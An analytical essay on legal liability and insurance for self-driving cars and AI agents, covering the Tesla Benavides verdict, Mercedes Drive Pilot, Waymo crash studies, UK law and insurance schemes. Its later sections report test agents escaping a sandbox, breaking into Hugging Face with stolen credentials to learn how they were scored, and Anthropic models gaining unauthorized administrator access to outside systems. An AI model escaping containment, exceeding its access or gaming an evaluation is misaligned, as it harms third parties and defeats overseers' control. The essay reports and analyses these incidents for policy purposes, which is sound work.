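| Where it works | Most roads, including city streets, with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Mapped highways, by day and in good weather, at limited speeds | Waymo's service areas in certain cities |
| Who answers for the driving | The driver, according to Tesla | Mercedes, while the system is on | Waymo |
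| Scale | About 1.1 million active Full Self-Driving customers at the end of 2025, by Tesla's count | An option on two models, in Germany and two US states | 271 million miles by September 2026, by Waymo's count |
| Status in late 2026 | On sale | Gone from the new S-Class and the revised EQS | In service |

### The driver who dropped his phone

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

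McGee told the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely, even with Autopilot on. Tesla still lost the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, so keeping a person in charge was not enough to protect the manufacturer.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that counted against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but didn't sound an alarm or brake. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. Autopilot capped the car's speed at 45 mph away from highways, so the software could evidently distinguish the two kinds of road.

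Tesla's records also showed 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned the car. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Users of coding agents have done something similar by writing rules that approve almost any command.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the claims but let a jury hear the other two, for design defect and failure to warn. In her view, McGee's admission of careless driving didn't necessarily put all the blame on him, especially since he had testified that he thought Autopilot would prevent the crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

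In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims. His share of the blame saved Tesla about $86 million, but the punitive damages cost it more than twice that. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement.

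The result depended heavily on who got hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee took most of the blame, but Tesla still bore some of it. A human supervisor therefore protects a manufacturer much better against the supervisor's own claim than against a bystander's.

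### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal reported, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August.

Four business groups, including the main trade association for home, auto and business insurers, support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none of these features was standard in 2019. They call the verdict against Tesla an "innovation tax" and argue that the company might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance at all.

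That argument is weaker for the first two features than for the third, because General Motors had since 2017 sold a level 2 system, Super Cruise, that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver's attention. But Tesla has a better argument about causation. The victims' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone anyway.

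Even if Tesla loses on liability, it may owe less than the $243 million verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calculates that limit from Tesla's share of compensatory damages alone, which gives $127.7 million and would reduce the total to about $170 million.

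### Mercedes accepts responsibility, then changes course

Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and the company brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch videos or play games while it was on, and Mercedes took full responsibility for accidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Drivers still had to take over when the car alerted them.

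Drive Pilot worked only on mapped highways, in daylight and good weather, and mostly in heavy traffic. Carscoops reports that its top speed eventually rose to 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany but stayed at 60 km/h (37 mph) in the US. Mercedes charged €5,000 to €9,000 for it in Germany. American customers paid $2,500 a year, a high price for a system that was useful mainly in slow traffic.

In January 2026, Mercedes released an updated S-Class without Drive Pilot, and it later removed the system from the revised EQS. Drive Pilot had been the only system in the US that let drivers of personal cars take their eyes off the road, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The removal looked temporary at first, because WardsAuto reported that Mercedes was developing a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. But by November, Mercedes' technology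 chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that the company planned to go straight to level 4, which he didn't expect to reach mass production until after 2030.

The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a level 2 system that can drive from one address to another, including through city intersections. It does far more driving than the earlier system, for which Mercedes bore the risk, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected California owners would get it in December 2026 and the rest of the US in spring 2027.

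### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs its own driverless taxis. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver across four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The latest comparison based on insurance claims covers a much smaller distance, 25.3 million miles. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re produced it in 2024. They compared Waymo's rate of injury and property damage liability claims per mile with that of human drivers in the same zip codes. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*.

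Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Compared with people driving the newest cars, Waymo's rates were 86% and 90% lower. Waymo could have been lucky to have only two injury claims, but even if its true rate were high enough to produce seven, it would still be about 70% below the human rate.

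Liability claims have an advantage over crash counts because they mostly leave out crashes that were plainly someone else's fault. However, Waymo supplied its own mileage figures and co-wrote the study. In July 2026, the insurance trade group NAMIC said insurers still needed credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they could price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

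A newer study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, counts crashes instead. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Companies have to report even minor contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

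The gap varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's own figure of an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles.

These comparisons have consistent results, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. They provide little evidence about other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that such studies can cover only operators that publish their mileage, and a company with a poor record has less reason to publish it.

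### How Britain moves responsibility to a company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance a question that *Benavides* left to a jury. A company can apply for authorization of a car that drives safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Once the car is authorized, the company becomes its "authorised self-driving entity" and answers to regulators for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorization, and the company commits a crime if it gives them false safety information.

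The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors generally can't charge this person over how the car drives itself, for instance if it runs a red light. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car properly signals for it, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on those duties.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer can also limit or refuse payment to a policyholder who tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update.

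A company that doesn't want this responsibility can sell a level 2 system and leave the driver in charge. But the 2024 Act makes it an offense to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full legal framework into force in the second half of 2027.

### Did liability decide which levels reached the market?

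Waymo can't shift blame to a driver, yet it wasn't the most cautious of the three companies, so fear of liability can't have been the deciding factor. Waymo has the advantage of control, since it maintains the cars, chooses the streets and can take the whole fleet off the road. Mercedes had to hand its cars to owners and rely on them to take over when asked.

Mercedes's reported reasons for dropping Drive Pilot don't include liability. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* cites rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers, and Internet Info Agency (2026) adds weak demand and technical constraints. A rough calculation supports this account. Suppose an owner used Drive Pilot for 2,000 miles a year, it crashed as often as the human drivers in the IIHS study, and each crash cost Mercedes $30,000. Mercedes would owe an average of about $240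 a year per owner, a tenth of the US subscription price. But a rare verdict the size of *Benavides* would use up a year's revenue from about 97,000 subscriptions. That risk gives a company good reason to limit a level 3 system's speed.

Regulators also limited Drive Pilot's speed. When it launched, the United Nations rule that Germany follows capped such systems at 60 km/h, and the rule allowed higher speeds only from 2023. Level 3 is also technically harder, because the car must keep driving safely for several seconds while the driver looks up from a film.

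Regulators got Tesla to change Autopilot before the jury did. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a recall in 2023, but still didn't restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. In early 2026, Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing after the state threatened to suspend the company's license to sell cars.

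Liability may affect how companies classify their systems more than how much driving the systems do. Tesla and Mercedes now sell cars that can handle most of a trip through a city, but both still require the driver to watch the road. They may require this because the systems still make mistakes that a person has to catch. The requirement also leaves the driver responsible, however, and it isn't possible to tell from public statements which reason led to it.

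### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Cars and software agents differ in at least four ways that affect liability:

- **Compulsory insurance:** Britain and nearly every US state require drivers to insure against harming others. An injured stranger can therefore usually collect something, and insurers accumulate records of claims. No general law requires this for AI agents, so many of the losses they cause may go unpaid and uncounted.
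- **Physical injury:** a car can kill people, while an office agent is more likely to lose money or business data. If McGee's car had somehow emptied a stranger's bank account instead of killing someone, the stranger would probably have had no product claim against Tesla.
- **Countable miles:** Swiss Re could compare Waymo with human drivers because both drive miles, and insurers had records of 200 billion of them. Agents have no such unit. Paying an invoice and deleting a database are both single actions, but they carry very different risks, and few companies know how often their own clerks make mistakes.
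- **A bounded task:** a taxi has to reach an address without hitting anything, and its operator can confine it to streets it has mapped. A customer can give an office agent a new tool and a new job in minutes. The invoice agent is closer to a taxi than a general assistant is, provided that nobody expands its permissions.

People have more time to catch an agent's mistakes than a car's. The driver of a level 2 car may have a second or two to prevent a crash, whereas a company can hold an agent's payment for an hour while someone checks it.

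## Do these pressures reach the most severe harms?

Liability, insurance and purchasing rules put the least pressure on companies to prevent the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it has, insurers limit what they cover, and customers' contracts don't apply to agents that a vendor is still testing. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No customer contract or purchasing rule governed those agents, though California has since sued OpenAI.

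### When the loss exceeds the firm's assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a firm facing a loss larger than its assets treats it as a loss equal to its assets. Suppose an AI vendor has $10 billion in assets, and its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, for instance by shutting down hospitals and payment systems. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the vendor can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year.

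Now suppose a safeguard that costs $300 million a year would halve the chance of a disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the vendor only $50 million, so liability alone wouldn't give the vendor enough reason to buy it. The vendor would need $60 billion in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

Liability gives the vendor even less reason to limit how bad a disaster could be. If the vendor restricted how many outside systems each agent can reach, the damage might fall from $100 billion to $20 billion, but the vendor would still lose its $10 billion.

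Negligence can work better than strict liability here. Suppose a different safeguard halves the risk for $80 million a year, and courts regard it as due care. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the vendor only $50 million, less than it costs. Under negligence, a vendor that bought it would owe nothing after a disaster, so it would save the full $100 million. Shavell found that this advantage lasts until a firm's assets become too small. The advantage also depends on courts knowing what due care requires for a disaster that has never happened.

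The largest vendors have more than $10 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at about $131 billion, which could in principle cover the whole $100 billion loss. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If Anthropic failed after a disaster, its suppliers could compete with the victims for what was left. Many start-ups that build agents on other companies' models have far less to lose.

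### Harm that is hard to bring to court

A large loss can also be spread too thinly for any one victim to sue over. If an agent's mistake disrupted payments and cost 50 million people $40 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no one would hire a lawyer over $40. A class action could combine the claims, but US courts would probably reject most of them because the losses are purely financial.

Proving what caused a harm gets harder as more agents are involved. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that agents from different companies might pursue a shared goal by unlawful means, such as fixing prices. Customers who overpaid would have to work out which agents took part and who was responsible for each. Blycha and colleagues think courts would struggle to trace the evidence without new technical systems to identify who is responsible for an agent.

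Some harm would never reach a court. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A person who lost a job in that slowdown would have no claim against the vendor. Even a vendor that could pay every judgment would therefore bear only a small part of the harm.

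### Thousands of claims from one fault

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects 100 claims, and if the losses are independent it will rarely have more than 130. So it can charge $130 million in total premiums and be fairly confident that it can pay its claims.

But if 30% of those companies use the same model, and a faulty update makes all their agents fail, the insurer will face 3,000 claims totaling $3 billion, or about 23 years of premiums. A 30% share is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments.

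An insurer can exclude such correlated losses, set low limits or hold much more money in reserve, which raises the price of cover.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described several of these problems in the prospectus for its planned share sale, which it filed publicly on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), based on a version Reuters saw a month earlier, reports that customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents. Anthropic warned that errors and security flaws could do more harm because it designs its agents to keep deep access to customers' systems and run on their own for days at a time.

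According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company also told investors that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims. It listed unsettled questions, including whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when those actions bind the person or company that deployed it.

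The warning matters most for very large losses, where customers have more reason to challenge the cap in court. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that the filing discloses some uncapped indemnities to customers and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance didn't fully cover.

Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's current policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage".

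Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every serious risk, because investors can sue over risks they left out. The warnings therefore don't show that Anthropic considers such losses likely. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

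### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated. Its agents got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

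About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the test's answers. The evaluation group METR, which investigated in August, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

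Almost none of the pressures on commercial agents applied to these ones. OpenAI was the model vendor, the deployer and the user, so no customer could set a spending limit, demand a stop button or refuse to buy. Hugging Face was a third party with no say over the test. The certificates that some insurers require cover particular agents on the market, not every experimental model in a laboratory.

Hugging Face could try to sue OpenAI for negligence, but the economic loss rule might block a claim for the cost of its investigation. The main federal hacking statute lets victims sue someone who intentionally accessed their computers without permission. It is unclear how a court would apply the statute if no employee had told the agents to break in.

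Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents simply "break loose". According to Free Press Journal, he indicated that whoever instructs an agent, whether developer or user, would be liable for what it does, but he asked whether an innocent user should pay for something unforeseen. In this case the developer and the user were the same company, so that question doesn't arise.

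Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, affected outsiders. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, which may reassure investors but doesn't reduce the harm to the systems' owners.

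### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its safety practices. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

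The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI has also said the July incident didn't affect customer data or the availability of its services.

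California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. These claims avoid some of the problems that individual victims face. The state doesn't need to have lost money itself, and it can ask the court to order the company to change its conduct before anything worse happens.

The penalties are harder to predict. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading communications as violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the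 alleged violations.

Other cases are under way. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported an earlier suit over the agents' attacks in September. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition demanding more information from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

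In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, proposes a way to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe. He argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts should sometimes add punitive damages for the much larger, uninsurable harm that the developer risked. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but Weil would not.

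If the vendor with $10 billion destroyed $100 billion, it would leave $90 billion unpaid. At a 1% chance each year, that shortfall averages $900 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a minor break-in that costs $5 million. If courts added $9 billion in punitive damages to each minor case, the vendor would expect to pay the missing $900 million a year. If the $300 million safeguard halved both risks, it would now save the vendor about $500 million, so the vendor would buy it.

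The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, the right amount would be $900 million instead of $9 billion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten about the chance of disaster from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The $9 billion award in the example is 1,800 times the compensatory damages. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives Weil's proposal some support. In that case, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But awarding $9 billion over a minor break-in would go far beyond that.

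The proposal also depends on a dangerous system causing smaller harms before it causes a catastrophe. Without them, a court would have no earlier case in which to impose the damages.

### Insurance that the law requires

Weil also supports requiring developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, finds that such a requirement improves safety if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but can reduce it if they can't.

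The table shows how a rule requiring $70 billion of cover would affect the $10 billion vendor. It assumes that the insurer charges only the expected cost of claims, and it leaves out the small cost of minor break-ins.

| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with the safeguard | Does the vendor buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $100 million | $350 million | No |
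| Compulsory cover, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $800 million | $700 million | Yes |
| Compulsory cover, and the insurer can't check | $800 million | $1,050 million | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | $1,000 million | $800 million | Yes |

No one sells $70 billion of cover for AI agents. The largest current policies offer about $50 million, or 0.05% of a $100 billion loss. If the government required far more cover than the market could supply, it would in effect ban the activity. For the most dangerous systems, where some people might welcome a ban, the government could impose one openly and decide for itself where to draw the line. A lower insurance requirement would mainly help victims of medium-sized accidents.

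### Pooling the risk between developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that the developers of the most advanced models could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. US nuclear plant operators already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. AI developers understand their technology better than an ordinary insurer does. They would also have a reason to inspect one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents.

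But there are few such developers, and they compete fiercely. Suppose the other members together promised $30 billion toward the vendor's disaster, on top of the vendor's own $10 billion. The safeguard would then save the group $200 million a year, still less than its cost of $300 million. Members might also refuse to show rivals how their models work, or use strict entry rules to keep out newcomers. A flaw in a training method they all used could hit every member at once.

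Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but let the issuer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could bring in money from outside the industry if investors could agree on a price and on what counts as an AI disaster.

### A government backstop

The US government already shares two kinds of risk that private insurers wouldn't cover alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large nuclear reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. The act limits their liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to pay for anything beyond it.

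After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which Trout and colleagues say froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which followed, requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. After a large enough attack, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year for the program.

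A similar backstop for AI could get victims paid and stop insurers from suddenly withdrawing, but its effect on safety is more doubtful. An office building's owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack, while an AI developer has a great deal of influence over how its agents behave. If taxpayers covered the largest losses without charging developers, developers would have less reason to prevent them. A cap on liability like the one in the Price-Anderson Act would also give a rich developer less reason to prevent losses above the cap, just as a poor developer has less reason to prevent losses larger than its assets.

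The government could charge developers a fee that rose with the risk, but it would need inspectors who could measure it. The nuclear industry has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. The US has no equivalent for AI developers. Without one, a government backstop would determine who paid for a disaster but do little to prevent one.

### Could the pressure make safety worse?

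Insurers and buyers can only reward safety they can see, which may encourage companies to produce certificates and logs instead of safer agents. The danger is greatest for rare disasters, because an insurer's losses stop at its policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers a company for up to $50 million and can require one of two controls. One would prevent a few routine $1 million claims, while the other would make a $10 billion loss less likely. The insurer would pay at most $50 million of the larger loss, so it may well prefer the first control, and a company that passes every audit could still be poorly prepared for the worst case.

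Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from investigating and reporting incidents. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write down their findings or recommendations, so that plaintiffs couldn't obtain them. The breached companies then found it harder to learn what had gone wrong.

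AI vendors may face the same temptation. If California wins partly because of the 80 incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, another vendor's lawyers might advise it to keep fewer records. The damages Weil proposes would strengthen the temptation, because a $5 million break-in could cost a company $9 billion if anyone found out.

However, California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so staying silent is legally risky too. Securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose, and Anthropic told investors that its own models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. Trout and colleagues would require companies to disclose severe incidents and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run an anonymous, voluntary database for other incidents. They model this on NASA's aviation system, which lets pilots report mistakes confidentially. Confidential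 reports help engineers prevent future accidents, but don't help victims prove who caused the accident that harmed them.

A vendor could also avoid customers' claims, buyers' questionnaires and much of product liability law by keeping its strongest model for its own use. Nobody has shown that liability has led a vendor to do this, and the vendor would give up the revenue from selling the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model that needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position.

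Withholding a model protects outsiders only if the vendor also limits what the model does inside the company. Anthropic's models write much of its code and carry out a growing share of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company has warned that misaligned models used internally could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or the training of future models. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as expecting to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. If he is right, it has a strong commercial reason to keep using its best models this way.

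Rules that apply only to products on sale would make internal use relatively more attractive. Negligence and public nuisance law can also apply to internal use, and California's case against OpenAI is about models that the company was testing and had not sold.
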